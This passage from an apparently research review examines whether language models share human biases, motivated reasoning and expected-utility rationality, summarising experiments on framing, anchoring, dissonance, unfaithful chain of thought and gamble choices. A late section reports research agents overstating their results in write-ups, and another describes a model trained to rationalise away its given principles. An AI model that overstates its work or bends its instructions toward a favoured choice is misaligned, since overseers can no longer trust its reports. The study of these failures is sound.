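The player has seen the ordinary sheep, so this is one of the 450 games in the last column. The valuable sheep is behind the player's door in 300 of them and behind the remaining door in the other 150. The player should not switch, because staying wins two times in three. In the classic game the host always reveals a goat, so seeing one does not change the chance that the player's first pick was right. Here the host might have revealed the valuable sheep, and would certainly have done so if the player had picked the ordinary one, so seeing the ordinary sheep is evidence in favour of the player's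 door.

Several models answered "switch", which is the correct answer to a different and much more famous puzzle, the Monty Hall problem. People usually make another mistake, which is to think that the choice doesn't matter. A student who had memorised the classic solution might make the same error as the models, but so would any system that relied on the most similar text it had seen. An account based on training therefore predicts the error better than a list of human biases does.

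Avena and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion to each counterintuitive problem, presented as the user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% from its earlier level when the suggestion was just the answer people's intuition would typically give, by 7% when that answer came with a flawed argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when another model had produced both the wrong answer and the explanation. The models were less persuaded by people's typical intuitive mistakes than by mistakes that models make. It isn't clear why, because the last test changed both the answer and the argument. Reasoning helped on the original problems but gave no clear protection against suggestions.

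The study has no human comparison group and uses only 20 problems, and developers have since released stronger models. But its results agree with earlier work by Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi, which Avena and colleagues cite. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that models often failed classic tests of bias because their arithmetic was wrong or their reasoning did not match their final answer, rather than because they made the error the test was designed to reveal. Someone who counted only wrong answers would have concluded that the models shared a human bias.

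### First training or later tuning

A model should acquire a bias during pretraining, the first stage of training, if the bias comes from human writing, and later if it comes from the way developers turn the model into an assistant. Two studies led by Itay Itzhak seem at first to disagree about which stage biases come from.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning. One of its tests measured the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a certain outcome. A model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by four, so under the independence axiom the preference should stay the same. It did in the original GPT-3. When the $3,000 option became certain, the share of choices for it rose by 24 percentage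 points in an instruction-tuned version and by 67 points in a later version that was also trained on human feedback. Mistral-7B and T5 also showed larger effects after tuning. Part of the difference between tuned and untuned models may come from the method, because the researchers inferred the untuned models' choices from the probabilities of the possible answers but read the tuned models' choices from the text they wrote.

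*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested 32 biases in two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The researchers tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random settings. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the instruction data caused the biases. For example, after its original tuning T5 leaned in the human direction on the certainty effect and OLMo leaned the other way, and most versions kept their direction when the data was swapped. The researchers found the same grouping by pretrained model in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

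The two findings are compatible if pretraining creates a tendency and tuning brings it out. But the grouping was weak. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Some biases also changed a lot when only the random settings differed.

A bias that comes from pretraining does not necessarily come from people. OLMo and T5 both learned largely from human writing, yet they leaned in opposite directions on the certainty effect, so human writing alone cannot explain the direction. The models differ in design, size and training text, and any of these could explain the difference. Both models were also small and were tuned without the reinforcement learning that developers now use. Cheung and colleagues found an omission bias only in the chatbot version of Llama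 3.1, which suggests that different biases can enter at different stages of training.

Huang and colleagues intervened inside the network instead. They gave Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 pairs of prompts, one encouraging the use of a heuristic and the other discouraging it, and found a "direction", a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the two. Subtracting this pattern while the models ran reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, but for errors of judgement it also lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points. The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01, where identical directions would score 1. The low similarity does not show that the biases have different causes, because each network arranges its internal units arbitrarily, and two networks could do the same thing with very different patterns.

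### The imitation hypothesis

Another possibility is that a model errs like a person because it is imitating one. To predict how a forum post will continue, a model has to reproduce the writer's mistakes as well as their knowledge. If this is the cause, a model might be able to work out the right answer but give the one it predicts from the kind of person who seems to be writing.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's maker, Anthropic, describe a general version of this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave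 sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

The account can also explain why models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests began to say they wanted to harm people, while models trained to write it when explicitly asked did not. Someone who secretly puts flaws into a program is probably malicious, but someone who does so on request is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their account, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. The cipher errors that McCoy and colleagues found are a problem for it because people do not make them.

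If imitation causes human-like errors, changing the character a model plays should change its errors. The evidence is mixed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that instructing models to act as a human participant barely made their choices more human. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 to answer as one of their participants, it still broke the conjunction rule much less often than people did.

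In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make decisions through a chatbot after either an easy or a demanding conversation. The demanding one required them to keep track of several musicians' fees and ratings, and it strengthened some framing and status quo effects. Language models then predicted each person's decisions from the conversation and some demographic details. Accuracy varied between problems, but the predictions showed the same biases and the same strengthening. Models in the GPT-4 family showed this pattern most consistently and did better than GPT-5. In people, the strengthening came from mental effort. A model might produce it just from having learned how people tend to choose under mental strain, although a complicated conversation could also have disrupted the model directly.

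If a model makes errors because it imitates people, human biases would be a good guide to those errors whenever the prompt calls for a typical person. They would be a poorer guide when the prompt calls for an expert, or when the training text contains no record of how people behave. An error that stays the same whichever character the model plays would need another explanation.

### Remedies that work on people

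A remedy that works on people but fails on models is evidence that their errors have different causes. A remedy that works on both is weaker evidence that the causes are the same, because one remedy can treat problems with different causes, as aspirin relieves many kinds of headache. Longer reasoning has had mixed results as a remedy, and researchers have also tried more specific ones.

People do much better on problems like the medical test when the numbers are given as counts, or natural frequencies. Jhang tried this on six model configurations from October 2026, with 24 new scenarios. In some of them, a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest, so a positive result has a probability of about 8%, 50% or 79% of being correct when the base rate is 1%, 10% or 30%. All six were already almost perfect when the problems used percentages, so the experiment cannot show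 whether counts would have helped.

People can also improve a guess by making another one later and averaging the two. This works because some of the error is random. Suppose that each estimate has a constant bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ, and that the random errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates has a mean squared error of

b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

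Averaging estimates never reduces their shared bias, b, and it reduces the random error only if the estimates are at least partly independent. If b = 3 and the random error has a standard deviation of σ = 4, a single estimate is typically off by 5. Averaging five independent estimates lowers this to about 3.5, but if the correlation between their random errors is 0.9, it is still about 4.9. When a model lists several estimates in one reply, it generates each with the earlier ones in its context, so a high correlation is likely.

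Jhang tested this in November 2026 on four models without built-in reasoning: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6. The models answered Bayesian problems and framing problems; the framing problems gave the same facts in positive or negative terms. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| What the model had to give | Error on Bayesian problems | Error on framing problems | Gap between the two frames |
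|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates, each with a weight | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates made answers to Bayesian problems worse and answers to framing problems better. The gain on framing from weighted estimates came largely from Gemma and disappeared in one of the comparisons that left out a single model. Averaging the estimates barely changed accuracy. In the replies with weights, the top estimate alone was off by 10.63 points on Bayesian problems, the plain average by 10.56 and the weighted average by 10.51. Accuracy changed mainly because the request for more estimates changed what the models wrote, whereas in people the benefit comes from combining the estimates.

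The same remedy, asking for several weighted estimates, could also have opposite effects on different models. Jhang measured how far estimates followed an irrelevant number, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means in full proportion. The remedy lowered the average for Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised it for gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. In another test, the models were told that something had happened and then asked for the probability that it had, which should be 100%. Asking for several estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 11 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.

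The third remedy, considering the opposite, asks people to think of reasons why their first answer might be wrong, and it reduces anchoring. Yechiam and Tarabeih tried a related method on GPT-4o, asking it to decide on all six coin tosses together instead of one at a time. The reported human choices then affected only the toss with equal gains and losses, where copying people does not lower the average payoff. This is promising, but comparing several decisions differs from arguing against one's own answer. Huang and colleagues came closer to that with prompts that warned models against heuristics, but these prompts made errors of judgement slightly worse.

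A remedy for a human bias can also overcorrect a model. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Jhang told models the outcome of a situation, then asked them to set it aside and estimate its probability from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower probabilities on average than when they did not know the outcome, the reverse of the human error. Without that instruction, Sonnet's estimates rose by about 4 percentage points. The models may have seen some of these situations in training, so their estimates without the outcome are not a perfect baseline. But a developer who added such an instruction to counter the human bias could push these models' estimates too low.

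## Whether language models engage in motivated reasoning

People bring their own motives to experiments on motivated reasoning, but researchers have to give a language model a substitute. They have used training, hints, assigned identities, political cues and the model's own earlier answers. The functional definition requires that an influence other than evidence slants the reasoning, and that reversing the influence reverses the judgement. Several experiments have shown this reversal, but few establish that the influence changed the reasoning and not just the answer.

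### Training that rewards one choice

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, on short decision problems. Some problems offered a choice between a payoff now and a larger one later, and others between a safe option and a gamble, which was the better bet only some of the time. In separate training runs, they rewarded the model for preferring the immediate payoff, the later payoff, the safe option or the gamble.

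For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses, each with reasoning followed by a recommendation. A response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 if it did not, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. Howe and Carroll trained the model towards the best response to each problem and away from the worst, and went through the problems ten times.

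They then gave each trained model about 60 new problems and a list of principles that favoured the opposite of the choice rewarded in training. The model trained to prefer immediate payoffs, for example, had to look for the greatest long-term benefit. Over the ten rounds, the models followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to fit the rewarded choice. In one case, the model took the immediate payoff, misread a principle about being helpful, and played down another about creating value on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

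Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose as training went on. To check these ratings, one of the two researchers rated 50 responses from the eighth round of the immediate-payoff model. The researcher's rating matched Gemini's in 27 cases and was within one point in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two groups, 1–2 and 3–5, agreement was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

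This is a reasonable check, but it covers one round of one experiment, and the person who did it knew what the study was testing for. Gemini also rated the "in a year" response as fully genuine. A more general problem is that Gemini could see the principles, so it may have treated disobedience itself as a sign of motivated reasoning. Its ratings did closely track how often the models disobeyed. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs.

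The experiment passes the reversal test. The model trained to prefer safety gave reasons for caution even when told to take risks, and the model trained to prefer gambles gave reasons to gamble even when told to be careful. The instructions cannot explain these choices, because they called for the opposite.

It is less clear whether the reasoning contributed to the choice. The main prompt had the model give its opinion of the right response before working through the principles. Training could have changed only that first opinion, and the model could have written the rest to defend it. Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to apply the principles straight away. With this prompt, the models followed the principles more often, but in most settings they still followed them less as training continued. Motivated reasoning also usually still increased, though less smoothly.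 These results are better evidence that training changed the reasoning itself.

The problems also concern preferences rather than facts, so a model that finds excuses for taking money now has misapplied its instructions without misjudging whether something is true. The training was extreme too, because every example rewarded the same tendency. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train on data that conflicts so thoroughly with its own instructions, and they do not know what would happen if only 5% of the responses were of this kind.

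### Hints

A hint can make a model favour an answer without any further training. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave multiple-choice questions to three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint towards each possible answer in turn. Some hints reported an expert's opinion. Others marked an option as correct in a tag, imitating an answer key left in the file. In the third kind, the conversation already contained a reply from the model giving that answer, and the user asked it to explain its reasoning.

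Mirtaheri and Belkin classed a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. Among the hints, the planted reply caused the most switching and the tag the least. Models switched more on common-sense questions and least on algebra problems, which fits the finding that people reason towards a favoured conclusion mainly when the evidence is ambiguous.

The researchers then set aside every response that mentioned the hint. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether the model would switch, based on the activity just before the first word of reasoning. The probe ranked a randomly chosen switch above a randomly chosen response of another kind between 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, a workshop abstract from 2025, reports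 that probes could also predict switching in Qwen2.5-7B from activity early in the chain of thought.

In one test on Qwen3-8B, another probe was used to identify which of four answers an expert had recommended. Its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even though it never mentions the hint.

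These results fit the idea that the model settles on an answer and then generates an argument for it. But the probe may have detected something else, such as how hard the question was for the model. A model is more likely to follow a hint when it can't answer the question on its own, even if its reasoning is unbiased. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the activity the probe detected causes the model to switch its answer.

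There is also a problem with calling these hints motives, because an expert's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers, recommends B. The odds of B against A become

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.1) = 2.8,

so the model should switch to B. Its mistake would be to write an explanation that leaves out the expert. That would make the chain of thought unfaithful, but not necessarily motivated. The planted reply is a better example of a motive, since a model's own earlier answer gives it little new information. However, a model might reasonably take a request to explain that answer as a request to defend it.

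### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Models also rationalise when the prompt contains no hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answers are "no" and "yes". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, but also wrongly answered "no" to the second 126 times. In one answer to the first question, it correctly reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. In an answer to the second, it argued that "south" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, models changed the facts between answers, for instance by giving the same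 film two different release dates.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as rationalised only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type, and this lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question the model got wrong more often.

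| Model | Pairs counted as rationalised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

Reasoning models had the lowest rates, but the rates did not depend on accuracy alone. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rationalised 1.84% of pairs, compared with 0.45% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about as accurate. Some of the counted pairs may have qualified by chance. When the researchers collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the pairs still qualified.

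Swapping the two places works as a reversal test, because a lean towards "no" favours opposite conclusions about the map in the two questions. The arguments changed along with the favoured conclusion, as they would in motivated reasoning. But the wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then lead it to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not settled whether the answer or the facts come first. Their best evidence for rationalisation is that the lean was already partly visible in the network's internal activity before the reasoning began.

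Nobody knows where the lean comes from. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B rationalised 3.25% of pairs, more than the 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a later model trained as an assistant. This suggests that later training did not create the lean by rewarding agreeable answers, since the pretrained model had no such training. The lean therefore seems more like the preference for the first option in a list than a goal acquired through reward, although here the model also argues for its choice.

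More reasoning did not always help: Claude 3.7 Sonnet rationalised slightly more pairs when it could use up to 64,000 tokens. With the larger allowance, it invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no" on some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information. This resembles Kunda's suggestion that a longer search can turn up more support for a favoured answer, but the starting rate was only two pairs in 4,834, so the increase is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

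### Assigned identities

Political identity is one of the most studied motives in people. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, told eight models to answer as one of eight kinds of people, defined by political and demographic traits. The models then did two tasks taken from studies of people, judging whether news headlines were true and interpreting numerical evidence on subjects such as gun control.

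A problem of the second kind might give these invented figures:

| | Cities where crime fell | Cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Banned carrying handguns | 210 | 90 |
| Did not ban it | 120 | 30 |

Crime fell in 70% of the cities that adopted the ban and in 80% of those that did not, so the cities with the ban did worse. The ban looks successful at first because that 70% amounts to 210 cities. Someone who favours gun control may stop at this first impression, while someone who opposes it has a reason to keep calculating. If an experimenter swaps the two column headings, the correct answer reverses, and supporters of gun control become the ones with a reason to keep calculating.

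Dash and colleagues found that models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to interpret the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited that identity. The 90% is a relative increase and the largest effect they found, not the average. A model that was right 40% of the time when the answer conflicted with its identity would, with this increase, be right 76% of the time when the answer suited it. On the headlines, having an identity reduced the models' ability to tell true from false by up to 9%. Prompts meant to counter the bias mostly failed.

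The gun-control task gives better evidence of a motive than the headline task. An identity brings beliefs as well as wishes, and beliefs can reasonably affect whether a headline seems true. But a table of numbers shows the same thing whatever the reader already believed, so the gun-control result is harder to explain by prior beliefs.

Slanted answers from a model assigned a political identity are easier to explain as imitation. A model told to answer as a conservative might calculate the percentages correctly and then give the answer it expects a conservative to give, without any slant in its own weighing of the figures. The failure of the corrective prompts also fits this explanation, since the instruction to play the part was still in force. An experimenter could ask the model, after it had answered, to drop the part and state what the table shows. If it then gave the right answer at once,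 the identity had probably changed what it reported rather than how it read the numbers. Slanted answers would be expected under either explanation while the identity is in place, but only imitation would give a reason to expect the slant to disappear when the identity is removed.

### Political cues without an identity

Pate and colleagues tested whether the cues that induce motivated reasoning in people also induce it in models with no assigned identity. They repeated four American studies, published between 2013 and 2016, with a total of 8,558 participants. In the first, people read about an energy law and which party supported it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law did not. One of the other studies concerned fracking and carbon nanotubes, another concerned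 oil drilling and a bill on young immigrants, and the last concerned tax cuts and an education bill. Among other things, these studies varied whether the text described the parties as polarised, how strong the arguments were, and whether the issue affected the reader personally.

The ten models came from five developers and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 4. Pate and colleagues compared each model's average opinion with people's across all the conditions of a study, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on order. Tau is 1 if the model and people rank the conditions identically and −1 if the rankings are opposite. With three conditions, if the model and people order two of the three pairs the same way and the third differently, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

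The researchers could calculate 22 correlations, which ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. Only three were both positive and statistically significant. GPT-4o mini had both the highest correlation, on the energy law, and the lowest, on the study of oil drilling and immigration. The models that were asked to explain their answers still did not match people, and neither did those given demographic details in the study of fracking and nanotubes.

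Many correlations are missing because models declined to give an opinion. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be compared in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not answer often enough in any. In the energy study, the type of motive affected how often three of the models declined. A cue can therefore affect whether a model answers, which a comparison of average opinions would miss.

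These results count against using models as substitutes for people in political surveys. They are weaker evidence that models do not engage in motivated reasoning, because the experiment may not have given them a motive. A reminder of party loyalty works on people who have a party. Pate and colleagues compared most of the models' answers with those of Democrats where the original results allowed it, since models tend to lean left, but a model can give left-leaning answers without wanting Democrats to be right. The correlations also reflect responses to both the arguments and the motivational cues, so a model could match people poorly because it responds differently to the arguments, even if the cues shift it in the same direction.

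Another result bears more directly on Kunda's account, in which a motive affects how strong each argument seems and so affects the conclusion. This account requires opinions to follow from judgements about the arguments. People's opinions mostly did, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that measured both. Every model with enough data had a lower correlation than people in the same study. The most consistent model, o3-mini, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66. If a model's opinion depends only loosely on how it rates the arguments, a slant in those ratings will not reliably change its opinion.

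Pate and colleagues suggest that any motives a model displays may depend heavily on the identity it is given. That would reconcile their results with those of Dash and colleagues, although the two studies used different tasks and nobody has run both designs on the same models.

### An essay the model has just written

In the experiments on cognitive dissonance, the motive comes from the model's own conduct. Lehr et al. had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him, and compared these ratings with those it gave after an essay on an unrelated topic. Before it rated Putin on four seven-point scales, the researchers told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. The second and larger experiment had 150 conversations in each condition. In half the prompts, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other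 half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, where higher means more favourable to Putin.

| Essay | Ordered | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between "for" and "against" | 1.76 | 2.32 |

According to classic theories of dissonance, people who write a one-sided essay under orders should hardly change their minds, because they can attribute the essay to the order. GPT-4o's ratings shifted a great deal under orders, about three-quarters as much as when it had an apparent choice, so most of the effect does not look like dissonance. Lehr et al. accept that some of it may arise because a one-sided essay in the conversation makes similar text more likely to follow.

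They argue that this cannot explain why the apparent choice increased the shift. GPT-4o might have written better essays when given an apparent choice, and the better essays might then have produced a larger shift. Lehr et al. had Claude 3.5 rate 600 of the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably weaken the effect of choice.

The shifts look larger than those in people partly because of how the study measures them. It uses standardised effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within each group. Repeated answers from one model usually vary less than answers from different people, so the same change in opinion produces a larger effect size. In the first experiment, the effect size for essays for and against Putin was 3.8, which would be enormous in people. The Harvard Gazette reports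 that, on the original scale, GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, which is a large but not unimaginable shift.

Cummins and colleagues found a similar shift when the user supplied the essay. They repeated the experiment in OpenAI's chat window, through its programming interface, and with the whole exchange pasted into a single message, and the ratings shifted with the essay every time. They argue that everything a model does depends on the text it is given and that small changes in wording often have surprising effects, so different results from two prompts are not evidence of anything like a self. In their view, a model does not meaningfully distinguish text it has written from text a user has provided.

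In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Both sides agree that the ratings shift, but they disagree about whether the resemblance to people is evidence about the cause.

Other evidence suggests that the apparent author of a text can matter. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tended to keep an answer when they could see that they had given it. The tendency disappeared when the experiment was repeated with the first answer attributed to another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when it could see the first answer and 31.3% of the time when it could not. A model that relied only on evidence should, if anything, have kept the other model's answer more often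 than its own, because an independent opinion from an equally capable model is more informative than a copy of its own. The general claim that models do not distinguish their own text from other text is therefore too strong, although this experiment concerned factual questions and not attitudes.

The dissonance experiments meet two of the conditions for motivated reasoning, because opposite essays led to opposite ratings and an essay written on request is not evidence about Putin. GPT-4o explained its ratings, but Lehr et al. did not test the remaining condition, which is whether it searched for or weighed considerations differently. Imitation could also explain the effect of choice. People who volunteer to praise a politician are more likely to admire him than people ordered to, so a model that predicts what the writer would say next would give higher ratings after a free choice. If this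 is right, the effect of choice should remain when the user supplies the essay but the conversation describes it as the model's free choice.

### Research agents that overstate their results

The clearest practical worry is that a model will judge its own work too favourably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test from October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a method of training language models that worked as well as a recent one designed by humans. In the human method, which the agents had never seen, a model learns from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In their write-ups, the agents made their results sound better than they were.

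These agents were far more capable than most of the models in the other experiments, and overstating results is the error that a directional goal would produce if training had rewarded reports of success. But an overstated report could also come from deception, a simple mistake, or imitation of published papers, which mostly describe methods that worked.

Selecting the best of many results can produce the same error even when the agent interprets each result without bias. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that have no effect, and random noise in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 1.9 points. An agent that accurately reports this figure will overstate the method's effect, as would a careful person who forgot to retest it.

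Training copies of an agent with opposite rewards could help separate these causes. Some copies would be rewarded for confirming new methods and others for exposing failed ones. If the first group overstated the same results that the second understated, and both groups agreed on how noisy the measurements were, a directional goal would be the likely cause. If both groups overstated the results, the cause would more likely be the style of research papers or a failure to allow for chance.

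## Whether more capable models choose more like rational agents

If AI systems come to resemble the rational agent of economic theory as they improve, more capable models should break the axioms of expected utility less often. Models should also break them less often when they can reason before choosing. The prediction about reasoning has better support so far than the one about capability, though mainly for choices between gambles.

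### Tests of the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of short questions for each of the four axioms. The model could choose either option or indifference.

| Axiom | Test | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask the same question twice, with the options in opposite orders | $100 today or $105 tomorrow | Different answers, or a refusal to compare |
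| Transitivity | Ask about every pair from a set of three options | Tell a lie that saves a life, tell a truth that causes a death, or keep a silence that causes a death | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Continuity | Offer a sure amount or a gamble, and raise the chance of the better prize from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points | $20 for certain, or a chance of $30 and otherwise $10 | Switching between the options more than once |
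| Independence | Compare two options, then mix the same third option into both | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each and otherwise $10 | A preference that reverses |

Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned in writing before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. One family, Qwen3, can run with or without reasoning, so part of the comparison was between the same model in both modes.

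The continuity and independence prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. Under that instruction, the gamble in the table is better than $20 exactly when the chance of $30 is above 50%. A model that switches once, at that point, shows that it can calculate an expected value when told to, but not that it has coherent preferences of its own. The other two tests often set no goal, so they are better evidence about a model's preferences, although consistent answers might still be guesses about what the user expects. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned in its chain of thought that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

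### Gambles, prices and unknown odds

Tak and colleagues next examined what a reasoning model chooses when given no goal. Their main estimates come from Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. In the basic task, it chose between a sure amount and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning switched on, its choices flipped sharply at the point where the gamble's expected value equaled the sure amount. Models without reasoning often responded only weakly to the difference between them.

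Maximising expected value is stricter than the axioms require. Someone who prefers a certain $45 to a 50% chance of $100 can satisfy all four axioms if each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Qwen3-4B's risk neutrality is therefore only one way of being rational.

People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. To measure this, Tak and colleagues used a standard formula in which a stated probability p has the weight

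w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, a 1% chance counts as about 7% and a 90% chance as about 79%, as is typical of people. Qwen3-4B's curve was close to a straight line. The model also showed little loss aversion on coin tosses with gains and losses of $5 to $14, accepting them once the gain roughly matched the loss. A typical person would want a chance to win about $10 before risking $5.

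People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a bias called the endowment effect, but Qwen3-4B did the reverse. Across a set of small goods such as a plain mug and a notebook, its lowest selling price averaged $5.17 and its highest buying price $7.89. If it acted on these prices, a trader could sell it a mug for $7.89, buy the mug back for $5.17 and keep $2.72. This makes the model's error more exploitable than the human bias, which only makes people miss some worthwhile trades. Tak and colleagues suspected that the model treated selling as a way to get rid of unwanted things. But when they described the object as a gift that somebody else wanted to buy, the average selling price was still only $4.13. They suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to set "fair" prices.

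The model also preferred known odds to unknown ones. When offered a bet on drawing a red ball, it strongly favoured an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion, but one such choice does not break an axiom, because the chooser might suspect that the second urn holds fewer red balls, or might be indifferent and choose the familiar option to break the tie. A fuller test would also offer a bet on black. Someone who strictly prefers the known urn for both colours would have to think that red and black were each less than 50% likely in the other urn, which is impossible. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that some people might want a system that faces real uncertainty to be averse to ambiguity.

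Some of these results extend beyond the one small model. All the models Tak and colleagues tested, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, showed the reversed endowment effect, and most preferred the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. Reasoning also made other models' choices between gambles more sensitive to expected value. The evidence for near-linear treatment of probabilities comes mainly from Qwen3-4B, as does the evidence for the oddest result, a fitted pattern in which the model needed less compensation for waiting longer. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, requiring larger rewards for longer delays.

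Qwen3-4B seems to maximise expected value on gambles by default, but a sentence in the prompt can change this. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act as though it felt mild fear, it stopped gambling altogether, however good the odds.

### Where there is something to calculate

These results seem to conflict with Kraishan's finding that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in managerial decisions, but differences in what reasoning can accomplish in each task largely explain the conflict. Given a choice between $50 and a 55% chance of $100, a model can multiply 0.55 by 100 and see that the gamble is worth $5 more. Once the chain of thought contains that figure, the wording of the question has little influence on the choice. There is no such formula for deciding what share of a budget to spend on promotion. A model can write at length about competitors and customers and still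 reach a number that the anchor may have influenced, since the anchor stays in the text it reads throughout.

Tak and colleagues' own results partly follow this division. Qwen3-4B came closest to the rational standard when the prompt stated the odds and payoffs. It did worse when it had to decide what a mug was worth or how much a month's wait should reduce a reward's value. The same explanation fits Jhang's framing problems, where step-by-step arithmetic eliminated the framing gap.

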